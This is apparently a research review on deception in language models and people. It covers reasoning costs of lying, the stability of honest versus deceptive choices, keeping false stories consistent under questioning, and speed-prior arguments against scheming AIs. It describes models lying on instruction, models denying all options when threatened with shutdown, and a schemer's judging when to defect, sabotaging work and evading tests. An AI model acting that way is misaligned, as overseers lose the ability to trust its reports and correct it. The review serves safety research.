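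The 10.3% figure for Gemma understates how much more it reasons when lying, because it covers only the runs in which Gemma reasoned at all. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28.4% of its runs as a truth-teller but in only 5.8% of its runs as a liar. Counting the skipped runs as zero would raise its multiple from 1.1 to roughly 1.5.

In Gemma, the increase in tokens also varied with the type of question. Gemma used 22.7% more tokens to lie about how a rule applies and 11.3% more to lie about what someone should do, but the difference for factual questions was not statistically significant. Morales and colleagues suggest that the factual questions were too simple to bring out a difference. However, if lying only added a fixed step, such as ruling out the true answer, the percentage increase should be larger for short traces than for long ones. Gemma's increase therefore seems to grow with the difficulty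 of the question. GPT-OSS used about twice as many tokens for lies on all three types.

### What the extra tokens are for

Some of the traces resemble the human process of finding the truth and then holding it back. In one, GPT-OSS worked out that the correct answer was D, ruled D out because it was playing a liar, and picked another answer. But the traces also contain other kinds of extra work.

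One of these comes from the test format. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones, so a model telling the truth could stop once it found the right answer, while a lying model still had to choose among the wrong ones. Gemma sometimes ranked the wrong answers before choosing, and Qwen sometimes looked for the most plausible one. Human experiments often use yes/no questions, where a liar has only one wrong answer to give.

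The models also used tokens to reason about the role itself. Some of Qwen's reasoning was about whether a liar must choose a false option or whether the role affected only what it said, and some was about whether the instruction was a test of its safety guidelines. Developers train most language models to be honest, and Morales and colleagues suggest that a model may need extra reasoning to reconcile that training with an instruction to lie.

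Morales and colleagues included the answers given without regard for truth to help separate these explanations. They expected these answers to take the fewest tokens, because someone who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to find it or hold it back. The answers took about as many tokens as lies in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29.4% more in Qwen. This makes it doubtful that suppressing the truth explains most of the extra tokens used in lying. An unusual role and a conflict with honesty training would affect both lies and answers given without regard for truth.

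The comparison is imperfect, though, because the models were not indifferent to the truth. Random choices would have been right 25% of the time, but GPT-OSS was right 76.1% of the time, Qwen 41.2% and Gemma 11.9%. Gemma scored so far below chance that it was probably often avoiding the truth, as a liar would. The instructions also conflicted, since they told the models both to think carefully and to disregard whether the answer was true.

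A better control would be a role that is just as odd but involves no dishonesty, such as always giving the letter after the correct one. A model would still have to find the right answer and then give a different one. If this took as many tokens as lying, the extra tokens used in lying would have little to do with deception. There is already some evidence that instructions can increase reasoning without any lying. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, adding a nudge towards a default option roughly tripled the amount of reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro did, perhaps because the model had to evaluate the nudge.

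If conflict with honesty training is the main reason models reason more when they lie, the amount of extra reasoning reflects a model's training more than its capability. Stronger honesty training could increase it in large and small models alike. Morales and colleagues point out that a model without such training might spend little effort on being untruthful. The same could be true of a model that had learned during training to deceive, which is the behaviour that most worries safety researchers.

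### When nobody tells the model to lie

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, avoided the problem of the odd role by never asking models to lie. In their main game, a model picks A or B and then sends a message to another player, who picks next. The model wins if the picks match, and the other player wins if they differ. A model that has picked A gains by claiming to have picked B, if the other player believes it. The prompt told the models to earn as many points as possible but did not mention deception.

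All four reasoning models that Taylor and Bergen tested wrote longer traces when they went on to misrepresent their choice. This suggests that the longer traces in Morales and colleagues' experiment don't come only from working out how to play a liar. But Taylor and Bergen observed the lengths of the traces without controlling them, so the longer reasoning could instead lead to the deception, because a model that reasons for longer may be more likely to notice that a false message would benefit it. Taylor and Bergen suggest that training for honesty conflicts with training for reasoning, which is close to one of Morales and colleagues' explanations.

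Whatever its cause, the extra reasoning could make lies easier to detect. OpenAI withholds the text of its models' reasoning but gives developers the exact number of reasoning tokens. Someone without that number could time the answers. In Morales and colleagues' data, time and token count had a correlation of at least 0.97 for the two models that ran locally and 0.78 for the one they reached over the internet. But so far they have shown only a difference between averages over the same set of questions. They did not test whether an observer could identify a single lie from the length of the reasoning, and they warn that a sophisticated model might learn to control that length.

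### Longer reasoning and more honest advice

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning changes a model's choice between honesty and deception. They gave models dilemmas in which honesty is penalized. In one, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Some dilemmas came from DoubleBind, a dataset they created, and others from the existing DailyDilemmas dataset, to which they added similar penalties.

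Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 30 billion) and Olmo 3 (7 billion) chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning. Some prompts specified 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, and others set no length. When answering immediately, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often as the consequences of honesty got worse. Reasoning made them more likely to choose the honest option, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but the length of the reasoning made little difference.

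Yuan and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Capraro and others in which time pressure made people more honest. If people are honest by instinct and need time to work out a lie, extra time should make them less honest, but it makes these models more honest. However, the human evidence on time pressure is mixed.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the content of the models' reasoning, such as good arguments for honesty, cannot fully explain why the models become more honest. They removed the final decision from Gemma 27B's traces, half of which led to honesty and half to deception, and had Gemini 3 Flash predict it from the rest. Gemini was right about 97% of the traces that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception, which Yuan and colleagues describe as no better than chance.

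That reading seems too strong, because the traces contain a good deal of information about the decision. Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive traces but only about 3% of the honest ones, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. Still, many traces that end in deception look like those that end in honesty.

### Why deceptive choices flip

Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive choices are "metastable", meaning that they last if left alone but give way to a small disturbance, like a ball resting in a shallow dip near the top of a hill. On this account, honest answers occupy a large region of the model's internal states, and deceptive answers occupy smaller regions that are easier to leave. Each sentence of reasoning moves the model through these states, so the longer it reasons, the more likely it is to reach an honest answer.

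Models switched from deceptive to honest choices more often than the reverse when the dilemma was reworded, when new reasoning traces were generated for the same dilemma, and when small amounts of random noise were added to the network's internal activity during reasoning. Noise made little difference when the models answered without reasoning, possibly because it had no chance to build up.

This pattern is weak evidence that deception is especially unstable, because most of the initial answers were honest. Suppose a model chose at random each time, with an 80% chance of honesty. On a second try, 80% of its deceptive answers would flip but only 20% of its honest ones, even though its second answer didn't depend on its first. Any answer that a model rarely gives will tend to look unstable in this sort of test. A better test would compare deception with other choices that the models make equally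 rarely.

Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem in another test by comparing internal states directly. They took the model's states at the end of two traces that led to the same choice, moved in small steps from one state to the other, and checked at each step whether the model would still make that choice. They then repeated this with added noise. The table shows how often the choice stayed the same along the whole path at one of the noise levels they tried.

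| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Honest, with noise | Deceptive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |

Deceptive choices were clearly more fragile in Olmo and the larger Gemma model, but hardly more fragile in the two smallest models. Within the Gemma family, the more capable model's deceptive choices were therefore less stable. If capability made deception easier to maintain, we would expect the opposite, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

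If deceptive choices are unstable, keeping up a deception is harder than the extra tokens for each lie would indicate. A model that has to choose to lie again at every question could end the deception by answering one honestly. With a 5% chance of doing so at each question, it would get through 20 questions only about 36% of the time, even if nobody ever doubted it. But Yuan and colleagues measured flips between separate runs. In a single conversation, the model can still read its earlier lies, which might help it stay consistent or might give it more to reconcile.

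The models in this study also chose the better of two options in someone else's dilemma, rather than lying to anyone themselves, and people had labelled which option counted as deceptive. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's recommendation may differ from what it would do under stress. In Taylor and Bergen's game, models played for points, and the versions trained for reasoning misrepresented their choices more often than those without that training. Thinking for longer may make models more honest when they give advice but more deceptive when they have something to win.

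### What a test of capability would need

To find out whether the extra reasoning that lying takes grows or shrinks with capability, researchers would need one family of models at several sizes, trained as similarly as possible. Each model would tell a lie and defend it through follow-up questions, while another copy answered the same questions truthfully. The researchers would count the reasoning tokens in every round and include an equally awkward but honest task for comparison. They would also have to check how well the lies held up, because a weak model might use fewer tokens by lying badly.

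No published study seems to have done all this. Taylor and Bergen found no clear pattern across four sizes of Gemma 3 in how often the models misrepresented their choices, but they did not analyse these models' reasoning traces. Their trace analysis did include two models from the same family, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Both reasoned for longer before misrepresenting a choice, but Taylor and Bergen did not test whether the increase was larger in one than in the other. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) compares how much open models of many sizes deceive, but not how much reasoning their lies take.

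*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) comes closest to testing whether models can keep up a lie under questioning, though it used only one follow-up question. With an instruction to deceive in its system prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave deceptive answers to 383 questions that it could normally answer correctly. It deceived again on the follow-up in 349 cases, and in 263 of those the second answer was consistent with the first. GPT-4o, which does not produce a reasoning trace, began with 309 deceptive answers and gave a consistent deceptive follow-up to 198 of them. o1 therefore maintained its deception in 69% of cases and GPT-4o in 64%. These figures don't measure how much reasoning o1 needed to do so.

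## Keeping a false story consistent

A single follow-up question, like the one o1 faced, is a light test of a false story. In a sustained deception, each new answer must be consistent with all the earlier ones and with anything the questioner can learn elsewhere.

### Why one lie leads to another

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* that facts are linked by cause and effect, so a lie about one can force lies about others. In one example, someone explains an absence by claiming to have been on a business trip. When asked what the trip was about, the liar invents confidential negotiations with a major client. The questioner takes this as good news and wants to phone the liar's boss to thank them, so the liar has to add that the boss is out of the office. The liar had no reason to expect to need this last lie when telling the first, and a phone call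 could expose it.

Keeping a false story consistent is hard partly because liars don't know which facts are linked. Yudkowsky imagines falsely telling a geologist that a pebble came from the beach at Half Moon Bay. It might be the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough, but a liar who knows little about pebbles can't tell how the geologist would catch them. Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate how many usable links there are, though he doesn't claim that every lie can be detected, because most links are too faint to use. A penny's gravity pulls on the Moon, but no astronomer could look at the Moon and work out whether the penny landed heads or tails.

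Honest people mostly avoid this problem, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training. An innocent person asked about the night of a murder can describe what they remember, and the details fit together because they all happened. The murderer has to invent details that fit together. Carlsmith has noticed something similar in Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the others, the villagers, try to identify them. Villagers only have to reason about who the werewolves are, while a werewolf has to work out what a villager would be thinking and pursue a different goal at the same time.

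Honest people misremember things, so their accounts contain some contradictions. A liar's story therefore only needs to be about as consistent as an honest person's.

### How fast the links multiply

Suppose a false story consists of *n* claims, and any two of them could contradict each other. The liar then has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to keep consistent. If each pair has an independent chance *q* of containing a contradiction, the story is free of contradictions with probability (1 − *q*)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

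| Claims | Pairs | Chance of no contradiction if *q* = 0.1% | *q* needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 96% | 0.11% |
| 20 | 190 | 83% | 0.027% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 29% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.7% | 0.001% |

With fifty claims, the liar must keep the chance that any given pair contradicts to about 1 in 24,000. A story with ten times as many claims needs an error rate about one-hundredth as large, whereas a lie with a fixed chance of detection per round needed a *p* only one-tenth as large to last ten times as long.

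Each new claim also carries more risk as the story grows. The tenth claim can contradict any of nine earlier ones, which gives a 0.9% chance of a contradiction, while the fiftieth can contradict any of 49, which gives a 4.8% chance. This is one way Grimes's "memoryless" assumption, that a deception's age doesn't affect its chance of exposure, could fail.

Treating every pair of claims as an equal and independent risk probably exaggerates the problem, though. Most pairs are unrelated, such as what a man had for lunch and where he grew up, and can hardly contradict each other. If each claim is linked to only nine others, fifty claims have 225 links instead of 1,225, and the chance of a story with no contradictions is 80%. Errors also cluster, since one wrong date can clash with many other claims. If contradictions among all 1,225 pairs always came in groups of ten, with the same average number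 per story, the fifty-claim story would have none about 88% of the time. When contradictions did occur, there would be at least ten, which would be easier to notice than one.

In other ways, the calculation underestimates how hard it is to keep a lie consistent. Some contradictions appear only when the listener puts three claims together. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language model playing a person. The model named its spouse, later mentioned that this spouse had died in 2004, and then dated the wedding to 2018. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three are not. Fifty claims contain 19,600 groups of three. The calculation also leaves out receipts, phone records and other people's memories, any of which can contradict an internally consistent story.

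### Avoiding the extra lies

Liars don't have to accept this burden. They can choose what to lie about, and they can often deceive without lying at all.

The simplest way to keep a false story consistent is to leave something out. The husband who was at the casino on Tuesday could describe his day at work and the traffic on the way home, and not mention the casino. Everything he said would be true, so his claims could not conflict. In *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026) tested whether omissions like this affect the rest of what people say. They had 145 participants follow a target who met two people along the way. Some participants then reported everything, some left out the second meeting and some left out both. The researchers compared only the parts that everyone could report truthfully, and found that the people hiding something gave more generic details,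 such as "eventually we got to the park". Leaving out both meetings instead of one made no difference to how many generic details people gave.

A liar can also stay vague. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recommends ambiguous wording, such as "I didn't walk up the stairs" after running up them. If the listener finds out, the speaker can claim to have been misunderstood. But vague stories are less convincing, and honest people tend to give more detail. *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites an average difference of *d* = 0.55, which means that a randomly chosen truth-teller gives more detail than a randomly chosen liar about 65% of the time. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* finds a similar gap (*d* = 0.49) for details that an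 investigator could check, and a larger one for alibis.

Another trick is to change one detail of a true story. The husband could describe a real evening at the pub and move it from Monday to Tuesday. He could then simply remember who was there, what they drank and what they talked about, as an honest man would. He would mainly have to worry about facts tied to the day, such as whether the pub opens on Tuesdays.

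Some lies have almost no links to facts that other people can check. Another commenter gives the example of lying about one's motives for past actions, especially if they were unclear to begin with. A third considers an AI that falsely claims that changes to its goals have not given it a goal that involves destroying humanity. The commenter saw no way to expose this lie through its links to other facts until the AI began to act on that goal. This is probably the most serious objection for AI safety, because the lie that matters most there is about a system's goals. Such a lie becomes easier to check once the system acts differently from an honest one.

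One objection in the comments is that most listeners don't care enough to check, so even obvious lies work. The post already partly addresses this by stressing risks that a liar doesn't know about. Genetic testing, for example, has exposed people years later through evidence they didn't realize they could leave. Consistency can also fail to protect honest people. One commenter points out that if someone powerful has prepared a false story well enough, those who contradict it may look like the liars.

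These tactics work only for some deceptions. Omission usually fails against a direct question, and a suspect who needs an alibi has to claim to have been somewhere. The argument about linked facts therefore applies best when the audience can ask direct questions about things it can check. Tests of language models also need to cover more than false statements. *LH-Deception (2025)*, which simulates long interactions, scores falsification, concealment and equivocation separately. *From Hallucination to Scheming (2026)* notes that a model can also deceive by leaving out reasoning steps that would reveal its intent.

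### What interviewers get from consistency

Contradictions are a poor guide to lying unless the interviewer knows something the suspect doesn't. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The table gives its effect sizes (*g*, nearly the same as *d*) and converts them into the chance that a random truth-teller is more consistent than a random liar, assuming roughly normal distributions.

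| What should agree | *g* | Truth-teller more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a single statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's statements at different times | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| A statement and the evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

Liars were as consistent as honest people across statements made at different times, which fits poorly with the idea that lies multiply out of control. The data were almost ten times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, suggest that liars use a "repeat strategy", preparing a story and sticking to it. Honest people probably go back to their memories each time, forgetting some details and recovering others. Liars may also know that people treat inconsistency as a sign of lying, and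 so take more care to avoid it.

A prepared story doesn't help much against evidence the liar hasn't heard about. Suppose the police have camera footage of a suspect in a shop at the time of a theft. If they ask about the suspect's day before mentioning the footage, a guilty person may leave out the shop. If they show the footage first, the suspect can admit to going in and deny stealing anything. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects (2021)* finds that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often when interviewers reveal it late or gradually, though it also reports that small studies may have inflated some of the effects. The method also requires evidence, which real interviewers often lack.

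Interviewers without evidence can ask questions that a liar hasn't prepared for. In one experiment, pairs of people either had lunch together or pretended they had, and interviewers questioned them separately. The lying pairs agreed less than the honest ones, but only on unexpected questions, such as where they had sat in relation to the front door. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* reports that comparing the answers classified 60% to 80% of the pairs correctly.

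Researchers dispute how well this works in general. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies of "cognitive" interviewing, which combines unexpected questions with extra mental load and encouragement to say more. They reported 71% accuracy, against 56% for standard interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalysed the same data and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that the original analysis mixed people's judgements with classifications by statistical software, that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data. When the two kinds of judgement were separated, accuracy was 78% for the software and 62% for people.

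*Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) tested whether interviewers can use these differences during the interview. Sixty students crossed a campus to fetch some boxes. Another 60 got the same instructions, a map, and five minutes to prepare a false story about having done it. Interviewers asked everyone five ordinary questions, then five more of one of three types.

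| Last five questions | Correct about truth-tellers | Correct about liars | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| About planning the errand | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| About places and times | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Only the questions about places and times look promising, and even their 65% accuracy was not significantly better than guessing. People who later read transcripts did better with the unexpected questions, so the answers seem to have contained clues that the interviewers missed. This suggests that a careful audience with a written record is harder to deceive than one listening live.

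Parkhouse and Ormerod also asked the students to rate how mentally demanding the interview was on a seven-point scale. Liars averaged 4.5 and truth-tellers 2.3, so supporting a false story under questioning was clearly harder than telling a true one. Unexpected questions raised the ratings by about the same amount in both groups, which matches the reaction-time experiments in which extra load did not widen the gap between lies and truths.

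### Language models under cross-examination

Kim and colleagues ran one of the longest tests of whether language models can keep an invented identity consistent. They based the test on a declassified CIA report about Hungarian secret police interrogations. A language model asked 50 questions, many of which followed up on earlier answers. It also searched the web for the places and organizations that came up, and repeated its opening questions at the end. The subjects were 63 real people answering as themselves and eight groups of ten artificial personas.

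Five of the groups used Gemini 3 Flash but supplied the persona in different ways. The last column is the first divided by the second, to account for evasive answers, which can't contradict anything.

| Group | Answers contradicting earlier ones | Substantive answers | Contradictions per substantive answer (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 6% | 86% | 7% |
| DeepPersona | 2% | 62% | 3% |
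| Nemotron | 3% | 71% | 4% |
| Descriptive Persona | 3% | 60% | 5% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 2% | 38% | 5% |
| Human Simulacra | 12% | 74% | 16% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no group matched the human baseline overall, because their scores also penalize evasion. Four of these five groups did better than real people on contradictions alone, even after the adjustment for evasive answers. The models lost points mainly because they said less, a tactic human liars also use. They also offered fewer facts the questioner could look up, though most of those they gave checked out. The chatbots on Character.ai, a commercial service, were more forthcoming and contradicted themselves in 25% of their answers.

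These figures suggest that the 0.1% in the worked example was realistic. If each of 50 answers contained one claim, real people's contradictions, found in 6% of answers, would amount to about 0.2% of all pairs of claims. For a model with contradictions in 2% of its answers, the figure is about 0.1%.

The personas were playing a role rather than deceiving anyone for their own ends, but staying consistent takes much the same work. They had an advantage over human liars because they could reread their earlier answers in the conversation. When Kim and colleagues repeated the basic questions about age, work and family in new conversations, the five Gemini groups gave matching answers only 79% to 92% of the time. To keep up a deception across many conversations, a model would need some way to carry notes from one to the next.

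Models may also abandon a consistent story when they don't need to. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games (2026)* describes a player interrogating a murder-mystery suspect played by a language model. The player bluffed that someone called Abel had a GPS tracker, and the suspect panicked and confessed, adding that it had made Abel up. If it had, it should have known that the tracker didn't exist. In another scene, the player pretended to be the suspect's lawyer and advised it to confess, and it did. These transcripts come from a game and were chosen to illustrate a weakness, and a model may confess because that is what suspects do in detective stories. They still show that an interrogator can break a cover story without finding a contradiction in it.

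*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a test that would be impossible with people. A model secretly picked an object from a short list and answered some yes/no questions about it. The researchers then copied the conversation several times and asked whether the object was the apple in one copy, the banana in another, and so on for the orange and the pear. A "no" is plausible in any one copy, but a model that answers "no" in all of them must have broken the rules.

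No model denied every object in the 300 games played without any threat. When the instructions warned that losing meant shutdown, Qwen-3-235B did so in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. These rates are weak evidence about skill at keeping a story straight, because a model lost if it admitted to the object and contradicted itself if it denied them all, so there was no consistent lie for a more able model to find. The experiment mainly shows how an audience can create such a situation by questioning copies that can't confer, much as the interviewers did with the pairs who claimed to have had lunch together.

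### Better liars and longer stories

A more capable agent should make fewer mistakes per link, because it knows more about how facts are connected. It can anticipate that the questioner might phone the boss, or know that the pub closes on Tuesdays. It may also be better at choosing lies with few links. Carlsmith expects deception to be quite easy for an agent far more capable than its audience, like an adult playing Werewolf with children.

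However, a large drop in the error rate can allow a much smaller increase in the number of claims. At *q* = 0.1%, a liar can make ten claims with a 95% chance of no contradiction. Reducing *q* tenfold raises that to only 32 claims if every pair matters, but to about ten times as many if each claim is linked to a fixed number of others. Real stories probably fall between these two cases, but nobody seems to have measured where, or how *q* changes with a model's capability. We can't tell from the PICon results, because the five groups that shared a model had contradictions in 2% to 12% of their answers.

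The effort of checking also grows. If the liar compares each new claim with all the earlier ones, the fiftieth claim takes about five times as many comparisons as the tenth, so the upkeep *u* would rise during a deception instead of staying constant. A capable agent might avoid this by imagining one coherent false world and answering from it. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who invents false but internally consistent accounts of the world as a hobby, reports that there is always another fact they didn't think of.

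Keeping a fixed story consistent for a fixed audience should get easier as the deceiver becomes more capable. But the deceiver only partly controls how long the story gets. A secret motive that never affects behaviour may need no supporting lies for years. An agent that falsifies its work and has to explain it every day to people who keep its old reports adds new links to the story with every explanation. An audience that was also becoming more capable would find more of those links.

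## The computation a hidden goal uses up

Even a hidden goal that needs no supporting lies takes up some computation that an honest AI could use for its task. Alignment theorists call this the speed cost of scheming. According to the speed argument, training may therefore select against AIs that only fake good behaviour.

Carlsmith describes two ways training could select against a schemer because of the extra computation it uses. The schemer might score slightly worse because it has less computation left for the task, and training favours models that score better. Training might also favour models that compute less even when their scores are the same.

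### Three kinds of extra reasoning

A schemer has to work out that behaving well serves its hidden goal, since its developers might otherwise change that goal. It also has to keep judging whether to defect yet, that is, to stop cooperating and pursue the goal. In the meantime it can act covertly, for example by deliberately doing poor safety research, though it doesn't have to.

Carlsmith expects the computation required to rise in that order. Deciding to behave well takes a short chain of reasoning, and the conclusion stays the same across tasks. Judging when to defect is harder because the answer can change, developers may stage false opportunities to see what the model does, and one mistake could expose it. Carlsmith compares this to deciding whether to start a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, set traps and control much of the information people see. A model that spends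 too much computation on this judgment does worse at its task, and training may correct it. Waiting too long to defect also gives developers time to make their systems safer, possibly with the model's help.

Covert action takes the most computation because the schemer can no longer behave exactly like an honest model. A spy in the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could do the same work as everyone else, but a saboteur would also have had to do damage without being caught. Sabotage also lowers the model's score whenever developers grade the sabotaged work.

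### Ten steps out of 10,000

Deciding to behave well is the part that takes the least computation, and Carlsmith roughly estimates how much. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and can do up to 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence on each input. If it takes ten steps to make this decision and only then starts on its task, the decision uses 0.1% of its computation.

A schemer might make up for the computation that scheming uses by having a simpler goal. An honest model has to represent the goal its developers chose, but many goals would give a schemer a reason to behave well in training, so training could settle on one that takes very few parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. The saving is probably tiny, though. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so a simpler goal would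 save no more than that.

The percentage of extra computation the schemer uses is a thousand times the percentage of parameters it saves. For training to favor the schemer, saving a given percentage of parameters would have to matter over a thousand times as much as saving the same percentage of computation. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect that, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". For one thing, a network might be able to decide to behave well and work on its task in parallel.

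A network that could do a million steps would use only 0.001% of them on the same decision. This calculation leaves out judging when to defect, for which the table adds some invented figures. Without that judgment, the hidden goal's share of the computation would become negligible as models grew.

| Steps available | Steps to decide to behave well | Steps to judge when to defect | Share of computation |
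|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 90 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 90 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the developers' tests have become more demanding as the model has improved, so judging takes a hundred times as many steps and the share hardly falls.

Higher stakes and closer scrutiny can both make it harder for a model to judge whether an opportunity is real, but higher stakes alone increase the computation needed slowly, while closer scrutiny can increase it without limit. Suppose the model starts undecided and weighs independent clues. To cut its chance of a mistake from 1% to 0.01%, it needs only about twice as many clues, because each clue multiplies the odds. Under closer scrutiny, each clue reveals less, so the model needs more of them. If a test looks exactly like a real opportunity, no amount of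 reasoning will tell them apart. Whether the share of computation used for judging falls as the model becomes more capable therefore depends mainly on whether the tests improve as fast as the model.

### Limiting the maximum or the average

A speed prior is a training process's tendency to favor programs that use less computation. The term comes from Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002), which is about prediction. Alignment researchers use it more loosely, and some have asked whether developers could strengthen this tendency enough to keep schemers from emerging.

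*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) distinguishes between limiting the maximum computation a model can use on any task and favouring a low average across tasks. Suppose half of a model's tasks take 100 steps and half take 1,000. A cap of 1,000 steps leaves 900 spare steps on each 100-step task, and a deceptive model could use 50 of them to reason about its hidden goal. But its average would then be 575 steps, about 4.5% more than an honest model's 550, so favouring a low average would penalise it.

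To find the lowest maximum amount of computation that works, developers could start with little and add more until the model performs well. To lower the average amount, Colognese suggests letting a network answer from an earlier layer when a task is easy, and rewarding it for doing so. Developers could also penalize reasoning models for each reasoning token they use. Companies have reason to do something like this anyway, because they want models that are cheap to run.

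Penalising token use has drawbacks as a defence against schemers. It doesn't affect reasoning inside the network, which needs no extra tokens. It might even make models less honest, since Yuan and colleagues found a link between longer reasoning and honest choices.

The speed argument also depends on a schemer repeating its reasoning on every task. If it could remember its conclusion, it could reason once and use the result on many tasks. Ten steps of reasoning, spread over 1,000 tasks of 10,000 steps each, would make up 0.0001% of the computation. Colognese therefore warns that memory weakens a speed prior, especially memory that carries over from one training episode to the next.

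Storing a conclusion has drawbacks, though. Carlsmith points out that a conclusion stored in the model's parameters takes up space there, much as a goal does. Training might also keep the conclusion "do well in training" and erase the hidden goal that led to it, since the conclusion is enough to produce good behaviour. A judgement about when to defect is harder to store, because circumstances change. Colognese adds that testing for deception strengthens a speed prior, since a deceptive model must use computation to pass the tests.

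### An honest program and two deceptive ones

An anonymous 2022 post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, makes the argument more formally. It compares three simplified programs by code length and running time. All three encode the fact that a world exists outside training and use the same search procedure to choose actions.

The honest program stores a description of the training goal and pursues it. The "fast" deceptive program stores the same description, a simple goal of its own, and a check for whether training is over. It pursues the training goal until training ends, then switches to its own. The "simple" deceptive program stores only its own goal, so on every task it has to work out that it should do well in training and what training rewards.

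In what follows, *c* is the length of a piece of code and *t* is the time it takes to run. The comparison below leaves out the parts that all three programs share.

| Program | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | *c*(training goal) | *t*(look up training goal) |
| Fast deceptive | *c*(training goal) + *c*(own goal) + *c*(check) | *t*(look up training goal) + *t*(check) |
| Simple deceptive | *c*(own goal) + *c*(link to outside world) | *t*(link to outside world) + *t*(plan for outside world) + *t*(work out training goal) |

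The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so it loses however training weighs length against time. The simple one is slower but may be shorter. If *g* is the number of steps of running time that training treats as equal to one bit of code, the simple deceptive program wins only if

*g* × [*c*(training goal) − *c*(own goal) − *c*(link to outside world)] > extra running time.

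(The post gives a similar condition with the inequality reversed, apparently by mistake, since the rest of its argument only works with the inequality as written here.) Suppose the program saves 900 bits of code. If *g* is 1, the prior favors it as long as its extra reasoning takes fewer than 900 steps. If a stronger speed prior lowers *g* to 0.01, the extra reasoning has to take fewer than nine steps.

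The post's author thinks storing a fact usually takes less computation than working it out again, because a search has to consider wrong answers as well as the right one. The author calls this intuition vague and invites others to test it.

One reader objected that a more competent program would work out the training goal in almost no time, so the deceptive program's disadvantage would disappear. The author replied that an honest program could then save the code too, by having the goal of finding out what each task requires and doing it. The deceptive program would still have to reason from its own goal to the same conclusion. The reader accepted this. If the author is right, greater capability can shrink the deceptive program's disadvantage almost to nothing but can't turn it into an advantage.

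The comparison leaves out important cases. Another reader doubted that training produces programs in which the goal is separate from the search procedure. The post also considers only which finished program training would favor, but a model might pick up the wrong goal early, before it understands that it is in training, and then protect it. The author agrees that the argument doesn't apply to an AI that is trained to guard diamonds and learns to fool the cameras its trainers use to check on it. In that case the deception itself earns reward, which could easily outweigh the extra computation.

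### Hubinger's doubts

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who mentored Colognese, agrees that deceptive models are slower than honest ones. But according to *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, he doubts that developers could make use of this difference in speed, because models trained to use less computation would perform too poorly to compete.

Part of the evidence is a pattern called double descent. As a network gets bigger, its performance on new data often improves, then gets worse, then improves again. The worst point comes when the network is only just big enough to fit its training data perfectly. If smaller networks count as faster, a search for the fastest network that fits the data would select one of that size.

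There are several replies. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* suggests that depth may measure speed better than size does, since networks of different depths can perform equally well. Carlsmith mentions Rohin Shah's observation that current models don't fit their training data perfectly in the first place. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests that a moderate speed prior would do little harm to performance.

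A further problem is that the fastest way to handle many different tasks may be to search for a suitable program for each one. A fast search may well select simple programs, which may be deceptive. Training that strongly favors speed might therefore still not produce fast programs inside the model. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes this as the central obstacle.

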